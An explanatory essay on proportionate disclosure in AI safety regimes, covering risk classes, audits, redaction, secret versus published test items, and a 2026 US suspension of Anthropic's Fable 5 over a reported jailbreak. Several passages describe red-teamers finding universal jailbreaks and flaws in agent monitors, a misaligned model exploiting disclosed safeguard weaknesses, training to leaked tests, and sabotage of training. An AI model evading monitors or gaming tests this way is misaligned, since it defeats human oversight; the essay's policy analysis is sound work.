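# Proportionate transparency in AI safety regimes, and the problem of opaque audits

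## What restrictions, risk classes and audits are

An AI safety regime is the set of rules, tests and checks by which companies and governments try to keep powerful AI models from causing serious harm. Some of it is law, and much of it is policy that companies write for themselves. It deals mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable when released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. The regime works largely through model restrictions (limits on who may use a model or which of its capabilities they may use), risk classes (levels that decide which safeguards or duties apply) and audits (outside checks on a developer's safety claims and duties).

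Restrictions, risk classes and audits all produce information that outsiders see only in part. A developer can announce a model's risk class and withhold the test results behind it. A government can test a model and publish neither the results nor the standard. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that the White House was doing this with its framework for frontier models. This secrecy may protect the public from people who would misuse the details, or it may protect a developer from embarrassment, and outsiders can't always tell which. The question is which facts should reach which recipient, and who decides. A recipient is any party given information: the public, a regulator, a legislature, a customer, a vetted researcher or a court.

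Developers are the companies that train the models, and they are the first to learn nearly all the facts about them. Government testing bodies examine models for dangers to national security and public safety. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department unit called CAISI until 2026, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. Private evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Transluce, also test models but have no state authority. Customers are the firms, agencies and individuals who use a model or build products on it. The public includes everyone who bears the risks, including people who have never used the model.

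### From training to release

Suppose a developer has just finished training a frontier model, M. All the information about M is still inside the company: its weights (the numerical parameters that training shapes), the data and methods used to train it, and whatever the staff noticed during the process.

The staff then run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. One might check whether M could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. That is close to a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Another might check whether M tends to deceive users. The tests produce scores, transcripts of M's answers and a record of which version of M the staff tested and which safeguards were switched on. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information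 rarely describes these test conditions in enough detail to show whether a result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

Outsiders may also test M. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US testing body had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The body's agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and only people with security clearances can see the findings from those tests. The body has also stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). Where testing is voluntary, the developer also chooses its testers. Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to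 *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

The developer uses the results to assign M a risk class, a level in a stated scheme that determines which safeguards or duties apply to M. OpenAI's scheme of April 2025 has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. If M reaches High, the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. If M reaches Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release M. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company can publish M's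 risk class without publishing the recommendation, any dissent from it or management's reasons for rejecting it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, but its recommendations for the industry now call for a strong argument at each capability threshold that the danger is under control. An outsider who wants to check such a classification has to see the argument, since there may be no simple test score to compare with a cut-off.

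The risk class may lead to a restriction. The developer might keep M for its own researchers, offer it only to selected customers, or release it to everyone with some capabilities blocked. Blocking often relies on classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them. A government may also impose limits. Whoever sets the restriction has criteria and a list of names, but rejected applicants may learn only that they were refused. Restrictions also reduce what outsiders can find out for themselves. If a company uses a system only internally or sells it only to certain customers, outsiders can learn little about it from the company's public products. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason why non-public information will matter more over time.

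When developers release a model, they normally publish a system card that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations from before deployment and includes the company's judgement that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than its Claude Fable 5. Developers choose which of their internal records to include in a system card, and they have not always published one on time. In 2025 the news outlet Transformer complained in *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results and that OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

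In an audit, someone other than the developer assesses whether the developer's safety claims are true and whether it meets its duties. An audit of M may take place before or after release. Auditors use evaluations together with other evidence. Suppose the developer claims that its filters stop almost every request for help with weapons. An evaluator could send M a few thousand such requests and count how many it answers. An auditor would also need access to internal documents and interviews to find out whether the filters run on every product, who can switch them off, and what the staff did the last time one failed. Brundage and colleagues include this access in their definition of a frontier AI audit. They want auditors to look at the whole organisation because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released.

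Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI developer, with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that frontier companies host them. As Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so the fact that an audit took place doesn't show how thorough it was.

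The audit creates another file on M, which the auditor holds, usually under a contract with the developer. The public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of audits. They propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. How much a developer may redact is still disputed.

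Anthropic also issues risk reports, which give its assessment of how much risk its models pose and the evidence for that assessment. Its system cards accompany particular models, whereas its risk reports appear every three to six months and cover all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic commits to explaining in each report whether, and why, it thinks the benefits justify the risks. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a gain in transparency but added that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

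Redaction means removing information from a document before sharing it more widely. Anthropic lists legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for redacting a risk report. A single report therefore exists in several versions. Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction in the public version exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general.

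| Recipient | What Anthropic's policy provides |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The unredacted report |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | The report, the executives' decision and internal feedback |
| External reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | The report, less only what the law forbids the company to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights |
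| The public | A redacted report |

### Publication, selective disclosure and explanation

People use "transparency" for many kinds of information sharing, and they misunderstand each other when one side means publication and the other means something narrower. Publication makes a fact available to everyone, as when a developer releases a system card. Selective disclosure gives a fact to a chosen recipient, often on condition of secrecy, as when a regulator receives an unredacted audit report. An explanation gives the person affected by a decision the reasons for it, in terms she can follow. If the developer refuses a biologist access to the full version of M, it would explain the decision by telling her which criterion she failed to meet.

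A developer can do one of these and neglect the rest. It might publish a system card of several hundred pages that contains nothing about the biologist's application. It might show a regulator everything but publish nothing. It might give the biologist a good explanation, for instance that her institution lacks a biosafety officer, without releasing any of the test results that led to the restriction.

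Publishing information can enable misuse, because attackers can read it too and no one can take it back. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are also legitimately confidential and hard to interpret without expertise, so publication alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in a frontier developer. Disclosing the information selectively to a competent recipient addresses both the misuse and expertise problems, but everyone else then has to rely on that recipient's skill and independence.

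Advocates of publication answer that many readers will catch faults that a few miss. An article in Transformer gives the example of an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering. OpenAI's tests missed the fault, and the article suggests that outside experts might have caught it. This is a reasonable conjecture, and a company could discuss such a fault publicly without helping anyone cause harm. The article's other main example is a model that can explain new ways to make a biological weapon. In that case, the article calls for biosecurity experts and government officials to be told immediately, which is an argument for selective disclosure. The public could learn that the capability exists without learning the method.

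### Trust and trustworthiness

Developers and governments often defend disclosure as a way to build trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thought this was the wrong aim in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. People trust a claim when they believe it is true, and trust an institution when they believe it is honest, competent and reliable. The claim or institution is trustworthy if that belief is warranted. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. O'Neill said in the Holberg Prize's interview *What ought we do?* that we should want people to trust what is trustworthy and mistrust what is not.

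Surveys of trust measure only people's attitudes. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Neither figure helps anyone judge a particular doctor or journalist. Similarly, high public confidence in AI auditors would not show that their audits find anything.

O'Neill sees two uses for audit. Those who oversee an institution need evidence to correct or punish it, and the wider public needs evidence to decide whether to believe it. The same document may not serve both uses. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the doctor from liability but is often beyond the patient's understanding. A long technical report on M might help a regulator find a weak safeguard and still be useless to a school deciding whether to let pupils use the model. A simple pass mark would be easy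 to read, but O'Neill warns that simplified ratings such as school league tables depend on assumptions that limit their trustworthiness. She also does not accept that professionals should get the audit while everyone else gets public relations.

### Contestation

Contestation is the ability of those affected by a decision to learn its grounds, dispute them and have the decision reviewed. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) gives a similar definition for decisions made with AI and adds the chance to seek redress. Most writing on contestation is about algorithmic decisions on individuals. The standard legal example is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) notes that Article 22 gives a right to contest significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing.

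Restrictions and risk classes are usually decisions that people make about an AI model, rather than the reverse. If the developer's staff turned down the biologist's application themselves, a right that covers only automated decisions would not help her. The concepts still apply, though. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders who scrutinise AI in American courts, distinguishes forms of contestation by who contests, what they contest and when. The biologist might appeal against her refusal afterwards, a scientific society might object to the criteria, and an outside researcher might argue before release that the developer had put M in too low a class. A statement of reasons could be enough for the biologist, but the researcher would need to see evaluation results.

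It is hard to contest a decision without grounds for disputing it. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a British government white paper that treats suitable explanation as a precondition of effective redress, and *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) adds that affected people also need information on how to contest. *Beyond XAI* also reports the objection that relying on contestation puts the burden on the person the decision has already harmed. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which draws on public submissions about AI policy, partly supports this objection: some people lack the ability or resources to contest a decision, and the design of a complex system is hard for an individual to challenge. In one of those submissions, the information commissioner's office in the Australian state of Victoria suggested that people whom an algorithm may affect in future should also be able to contest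 it. The suggestion fits frontier models rather well, because most of the people a mistaken risk class would endanger have never applied to the developer for anything and will never receive a decision they could appeal.

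## When a duty to disclose is proportionate

A disclosure can achieve something and still impose too great a burden. Many courts use a test called proportionality when a government limits someone's rights for the public good. The burden must serve a legitimate aim, be suited to that aim and necessary for it, and not outweigh what it achieves. This section uses the test as a way of reasoning, not as a statement of the law on AI, because courts would not always protect a developer's wish to keep a file private.

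### The four steps

The British version of the test derives from a Canadian judgment, *R v Oakes* (1986), as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains. Lord Reed, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, set it out in four steps:

1. Aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
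3. Necessity: could a less intrusive measure have worked without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Balance: does the measure's contribution to the objective outweigh its effects on the people whose rights it limits?

Lord Reed set out his four steps in the UK Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury had ordered Britain's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The judges struck the order down by five votes to four. The majority thought that any comparable bank posed the same risk, so singling out this one was arbitrary and disproportionate to anything the order could achieve. The minority, which included Lord Reed, allowed ministers a wide margin of judgement and found the order proportionate. The court in the later case of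 *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* still relied on his four steps. The test is unlikely to settle disputes about AI by itself, since the nine judges in *Bank Mellat* largely agreed on it and still split almost evenly on the answer.

The majority's version of the necessity step, which UK Human Rights Blog (2013) quotes, is whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure. Lord Reed adds that the alternative must not unacceptably compromise the objective. Without his addition, almost any duty to publish would fail this step, because a narrower disclosure is nearly always possible, even though it usually achieves a little less.

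Suppose a law requires developers to publish the results of their cyber evaluations, which test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Protecting computer networks is an important enough aim. The duty is suitable if readers can use the results, perhaps to strengthen a network or to challenge a risk class that looks too low, but not if developers can satisfy it with scores that no outsider can interpret. Necessity is harder to judge. If a regulator could read the results in private and order the same fixes, publication would add a burden without adding protection. But private review would achieve less if the regulator were short of staff or reluctant to admit that it had cleared a dangerous model. The final step is to weigh the benefits of publication against its drawbacks.

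### The burden of keeping secrets

Secrecy also burdens people, because it stops them from learning about risks they face. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, apply a version of the same test to governments that withhold information. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them in consultation with more than 500 experts. They are guidance for lawmakers and officials and have no legal force of their own.

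Under the Principles, a government may withhold information on national security grounds only where the law provides for it and disclosure would pose "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm". That risk must outweigh the public interest in disclosure, and withholding must be the least restrictive way to prevent the harm. The authority seeking secrecy must prove all this with specific reasons, and a minister's certificate is not conclusive. Embarrassment to the government is irrelevant. To keep the White House's framework for testing frontier models secret, officials would therefore have to identify the harm that publishing it would cause. If only a few passages would help an attacker, they would have to remove those and publish the rest.

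The Principles also allow a business to cite national security as its reason for withholding information only if a public authority responsible for national security authorises or confirms the claim. M's developer could not make that judgement alone, though it could still rely on other grounds, such as trade secrecy. The right to information in the Principles covers what public authorities hold or have a legal right to see. It would therefore cover a risk report that the developer must file with a regulator, but probably not a private memo between two of its engineers.

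Whoever imposes a duty to publish has to justify it, and so does whoever refuses to publish. When no one knows whether publishing a fact would help attackers, neither can meet the burden of proof. Defenders of secrecy have a good argument in such cases, because officials can release a secret later but can't withdraw it once it is published. The argument is strongest in the first weeks after a discovery and weakens as people fix the problem. The Principles allow for this by requiring officials to name the date, condition or event that will end the secrecy. Extending it past the legal deadline requires a new decision by someone other than the original decision-maker.

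### How disclosure does harm

Disclosure saves attackers work. Someone who wants to get past M's filters must try many approaches, most of which fail, and a document describing the filters or the attacks they missed would show him where to start. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. Describing a company's monitors and classifiers can expose a specific weakness, while describing how it trains a model to behave well generally will not. The reader who exploits that weakness might be a misaligned AI model rather than a person.

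The same details are useful to people who want to fix the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the British and American testing bodies access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request), and their findings helped strengthen the safeguards. The security risk of a disclosure therefore depends heavily on who receives it.

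Trade secrets lose their value when rivals learn them. A competitor who reads how M's developer uses AI in its training process can copy the method without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. Even naming the model family behind an internal system could disclose a new training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a company announced it was moving much of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. Delaying publication reduces some of these harms, and Charnock and colleagues suggest giving details of the model family to auditors and regulators first and publishing them a little later.

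Publishing test questions damages the test because a developer can train a model on them, either on purpose or by collecting web pages that contain them. The model can then pass without the ability or restraint that the test should measure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses a question's power to distinguish between models as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z). The first factor is largest when the question's difficulty, θ, matches the capability of the best models, c. In the second factor, z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models can anticipate the question. If leaks raise z from 0 to 0.7, the question keeps 30% of its power.

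In Esposito and Zhang's model, publishing questions raises z and makes the test less valid. Publishing procedures, such as who writes the questions and when the testers retire them, makes the test more valid by making the testing body more accountable. Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of both effects and measure neither. They cite some outside evidence for the harm from publishing questions, in the form of documented cases of test material contaminating the training data of GPT-4 and other models, but the benefit of open procedures is more of a conjecture.

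Compliance takes staff time and computing power. Charnock and colleagues point out that complex tests of AI research and software engineering are hard to run reliably. They expect most of the burden of reporting to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process, but they did not estimate how large it would be.

Disclosure can also make people less candid. An engineer who expects journalists to read her memo may soften her doubts, and a company that must publish whatever it finds may search less thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could promise confidentiality to get franker answers. Whether such promises work is an empirical question, and other industries have more experience with them than AI developers do.

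Charnock and colleagues also count damage to a developer's reputation as a risk, although they think the benefits usually outweigh it. Embarrassment would not count at all by the standard of the Tshwane Principles. That seems right for developers too, because one purpose of disclosure is to expose poor safety practice. However, if fear of embarrassment stops staff from recording problems, regulators and the company's own safety teams lose information they need, and that loss should be weighed against the benefits of disclosure.

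### Why duties depend on size and capability

The same reporting duty takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If a full set of reports costs $1 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on reporting, while one with $2 million would spend half. The benefit of the reports depends on how much harm the developer's models could do. Lawmakers therefore reserve the heaviest duties for developers above a threshold of computing power, revenue, capability, or some combination of these.

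Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against hardware records. Historically, more compute has tended to produce more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that lawmakers meant it to catch. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can also gain much of the larger model's ability with little training compute. Charnock and colleagues note that computation during use can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. The threshold can also catch models unnecessarily, such as one that took a lot of compute to train but is mediocre or has only a narrow, harmless use.

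Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, and a revenue threshold spares start-ups and university groups. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory may have a frontier model and no sales, and a large retailer may train only harmless models. A developer that used M only to speed up its own research would earn nothing directly from it, however dangerous that use might be.

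Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the duty applies. If the developer does the testing, a half-hearted effort will find fewer dangerous capabilities and so bring fewer duties. Tests also become less informative over time. Esposito and Zhang describe how models master the easier questions first, until a high score no longer distinguishes the best models from each other.

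Because these measures have different weaknesses, a law could combine them. Compute could determine which developers have to test, and the test results could determine how much they have to report. A revenue threshold could exempt small firms from routine paperwork but not from telling a regulator about a dangerous result. Charnock and colleagues cite a related proposal, in which the depth of a report would depend on how much capability or risk had risen since the last one. If neither had risen much over a quarter, a developer could mostly reaffirm its earlier safety argument.

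### From the existence of a review to its test items

Someone who decides to disclose a review of M must still decide how much of it to reveal. The table lists types of information, from those that are usually safest to publish to the most sensitive.

| Item | Example for M | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| That a review exists | A government body is testing M | Rivals learn of an unreleased model |
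| Its criteria | M must refuse to help attack power grids | Very narrow criteria give away the test |
| Its outcome | M failed, and the developer has restricted it | Attackers learn of a weakness before the developer fixes it |
| Its reasons | The filters missed requests that users split across several conversations | Attackers learn what kind of weakness to look for |
| Its evidence | Transcripts, logs and interviews with staff | Methods of attack and trade secrets leak, and staff become less candid |
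| Its test items | The exact prompts and tasks | Developers train to the test, and attackers can reuse the prompts |

Under the Tshwane Principles, a need to protect the later items would not justify withholding the earlier ones. An authority should normally confirm or deny that it holds requested information, and give written reasons if it refuses to release it. It should also disclose the harmless parts of a document and indicate how much it is withholding, for instance with a page estimate. The public should have access to the rules for classifying information even when the information is secret.

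The order is only a rule of thumb. An attacker could learn more from a failure on a very specific criterion than from a page of general reasons. A numerical score is part of the evidence, but it may be safer to publish than a sentence explaining exactly how a filter failed. Whoever prepares the public version has to consider what a hostile reader could do with each passage.

### Weighing disclosures about internal models

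Charnock and colleagues did this kind of weighing for models that developers use on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core systems. They include models that are also available to the public, because most concerns apply whether or not outsiders can use the model. They group the information into capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance.

Information about capabilities, such as scores on research benchmarks and the share of computing power that goes to internal models, would help outsiders see how fast a company is automating its own research. The main risks are that disclosure would expose the company's strategy and intensify competition. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give sensitive figures to regulators, or to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements.

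Information about how models are used shows how much damage an accident could do. A model that writes code for a few minutes under supervision is less worrying than one that changes the training process for days without human direction. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing the broad types of task and sharing details of particular workflows and the models' autonomy with trusted third parties. For safeguards, they similarly propose giving the public a general account and sending the security-critical details to outside experts through secure channels.

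Governance covers matters such as who may use an internal model, which uses the company prohibits and how staff can report concerns. Much of this is safe to publish. The main drawbacks Charnock and colleagues identify are embarrassment, weaker self-scrutiny and the risk that a developer will cite a competitor's worse practices to excuse its own.

They recommend giving priority to four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

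- which worrying model behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what methods

Much of their case for this selection is that developers already disclose similar information or will soon have to. They argue, for example, that the EU's code of practice already requires reports of serious incidents, so telling American state regulators which behaviours a company monitors would add little work. This shows that the extra burden is low, but not that the information is worth having. It also supports private reports better than publication, since a document that is easy to send to a second regulator may still be risky to publish. The last item on the list,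 the percentage of changes that experts review, has the best independent argument. An error or act of sabotage in the training process could spread to later models, and this percentage would give outsiders a rough idea of the danger without revealing which changes go unchecked.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They accept that outsiders may be unable to verify these reports. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can hold the reports against them later. This is rather optimistic, since a false report endangers a company only if someone eventually sees the facts inside the company. They do mention one encouraging precedent from 2026, when METR examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and assessed the risks across all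 four companies.

### Why criteria can be public when test items cannot

Verification also matters because a developer may save money by breaking the rules. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A developer can save 2 (in millions of dollars, say) by leaving out a required safeguard. If it cares only about money, it will comply when:

inspection rate × detection rate × fine ≥ saving from non-compliance

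Suppose the regulator inspects half of all developers, an inspection detects a missing safeguard 80% of the time, and the fine is 10. The expected fine is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, which is more than 2, so the developer complies. Now suppose the regulator publishes its test items. The developer can train M to pass those items without building the safeguard, and the detection rate falls to 30%. The expected fine is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5, so the developer does better by breaking the rule.

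Deterrence in this example fails once the detection rate drops below 0.4. The regulator could publish the items and compensate by inspecting at least two-thirds of developers or by raising the fine to about 13.3, but extra inspections cost money and the law may cap the fine. Publishing the criteria instead keeps the detection rate near 0.8. If the developer knows that M must refuse to help attack power grids but doesn't know the questions, its best preparation is to make M refuse. The developer also knows what it has to do to comply.

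Revealing more can make sense when inspectors are scarce. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004) compares exams with police patrols. If there are few police, announcing where they are will at least stop speeding on those roads, but if there are many, or if fines are high, secrecy makes drivers obey the law everywhere. The numbers above give the same result. Suppose ten hazards each have their own safeguard, and ignoring any one of them saves the developer 2 and risks a fine of 10. If the regulator secretly tests for one hazard chosen at random, the expected fine for ignoring each is 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8, so the developer ignores all ten. If the regulator announces which hazard it will test, the expected fine for that one rises to 8, and the developer deals with it. If the regulator has the staff to test five, it should keep the choice secret, because the expected fine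 for each hazard is then 4 and the developer will deal with all ten. Even a regulator that announces the hazard can keep the test questions secret.

A regulator also has to decide whether to announce how thoroughly it will inspect. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) modelled this choice for machine unlearning, the removal of the influence of someone's data from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete the data, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. Weaker deletion preserves more of the trained model's accuracy but is easier to detect. In the paper's simplified version, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−mε), where m is the number of tests and ε is higher when deletion is weaker. With ε at 0.5, the auditor catches the company 63% of the time with two tests and 86% with four.

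If the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, she cannot use it to influence the company's decision, so she adds tests for as long as each one brings in more in expected fines than it costs. If she announces the number first, she can take the company's reaction into account. She could always announce the number she would have chosen in secret, so announcing never makes her worse off, and Lin and colleagues prove that it makes her strictly better off. But "better off" refers to a payoff that combines fines, the cost of testing and the thoroughness of deletion. If she gives enough weight to fines and costs, she will announce fewer tests than she would have run in secret, and the company will delete less thoroughly.

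The model therefore supports announcing how intensively the auditor will inspect. It has no bearing on whether to publish test items, which stay secret in both versions. It also assumes that the tests are independent of one another and equally costly, that a single failed test counts as non-compliance, that the fine is fixed, and that the auditor knows a good deal about the company's AI model. These assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. Lin and colleagues calibrated their simulations on a small AI model that recognises handwritten digits. Their auditor also treats fines as income, whereas a safety regulator should prefer that developers comply.

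### One cyber finding and three recipients

In a hypothetical case, testers find that a certain sequence of prompts gets M to break into a program that many water companies use to control their pumps. The program's maker has not yet fixed the flaw. Any disclosure would aim to prevent an attack. That aim is plainly important enough, but the results of the other steps depend on who receives the disclosure.

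The regulator should receive the whole finding at once, including the prompts, so that it can reproduce the result, judge whether the developer's restriction on M works and warn other agencies. A summary would be less intrusive, but the regulator would have to take the developer's word for what it left out. The main drawback of sharing the prompts is that one more organisation could leak them, though secure handling can reduce that risk. The Tshwane Principles likewise state that oversight bodies should see everything relevant to their work, whatever its classification, and keep legitimate secrets.

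Disclosing the prompts to the public would fail the test, because most people could do nothing useful with them and an attacker could use them the same day. The Principles allow governments to withhold specific measures for protecting critical infrastructure if those measures depend on secrecy. They also set a strong presumption in favour of releasing information that would help people understand or reduce a threat to public safety, including one from a private company. A short public notice could respect both provisions. It would state that testers had found a serious cyber capability in M, what the developer had restricted and whether people needed to take any precautions. The prompts and the name of the program could stay secret until a stated point, such as 30 days after the program's maker releases a fix.

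The information a customer needs depends on the software it runs. A water company that uses the program should learn the program's name, the affected versions and what to do until there is a fix, which might mean disconnecting the pumps from the internet. It does not need the prompts. A law firm that uses M to draft letters needs only the public notice. If hundreds of water companies use the program, the developer should assume that the warning will leak and include only what the companies need to protect themselves. The program's maker, which may not be a customer of the developer, needs to know exactly how M broke in because it has to write the fix.

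## Government review before release and the restrictions of 2026

In June 2026, American officials learned of a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models and in effect forced the company to withdraw it, without giving the company a written account of the problem. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models before release.

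### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 deals with "covered frontier models". Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

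The order instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber agency CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process within 60 days and use it to set the threshold. The NSA director determines which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore expects that developers of models with significant cyber capabilities will have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

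The order classifies only the benchmarking process. It also requires officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, but does not require them to keep that framework secret. The administration later chose not to publish it.

Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. In the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It doesn't define trusted partners, but it gives secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure as the purposes for choosing them.

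The framework is voluntary in the sense that no developer has to take part and the order creates no penalty for staying out. Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. But agencies keep their existing legal powers, including any to restrict a model. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it to end a review that dragged on for 60 days. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* warned that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

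### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The department used its export control powers, not the new executive order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the directive was the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

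Anthropic wrote that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government's letter included no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Customers learned from the same statement that both models were unavailable, that Anthropic's other models still worked, and that the company had no date for restoring access. A US official confirmed the directive, but the public got its first account of the reasons from Anthropic, which disputed them.

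Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

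If Anthropic is right, the directive had the same fault that the majority found in the *Bank Mellat* order, which singled out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. But Anthropic is an interested party, and officials may have had a stronger case than it acknowledges. Because Fable 5 was a restricted version of a model with exceptional hacking ability, a small gap in its safeguards might have led to a larger one, and nobody could be sure of the gap's extent within a few hours. The government could have made this argument publicly without describing the jailbreak.

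Published accounts disagree about how long the suspension lasted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounded it to two weeks, while a letter from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) gives 18 days and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives 19. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and general users regained Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after they lost it. The government had already approved a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June.

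The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's published commitments were earlier government access to important models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier interrupted harmless coding work more often, so customers bore part of the burden of a settlement negotiated out of their sight. Outsiders still can't tell which of these changes the government demanded and which Anthropic offered.

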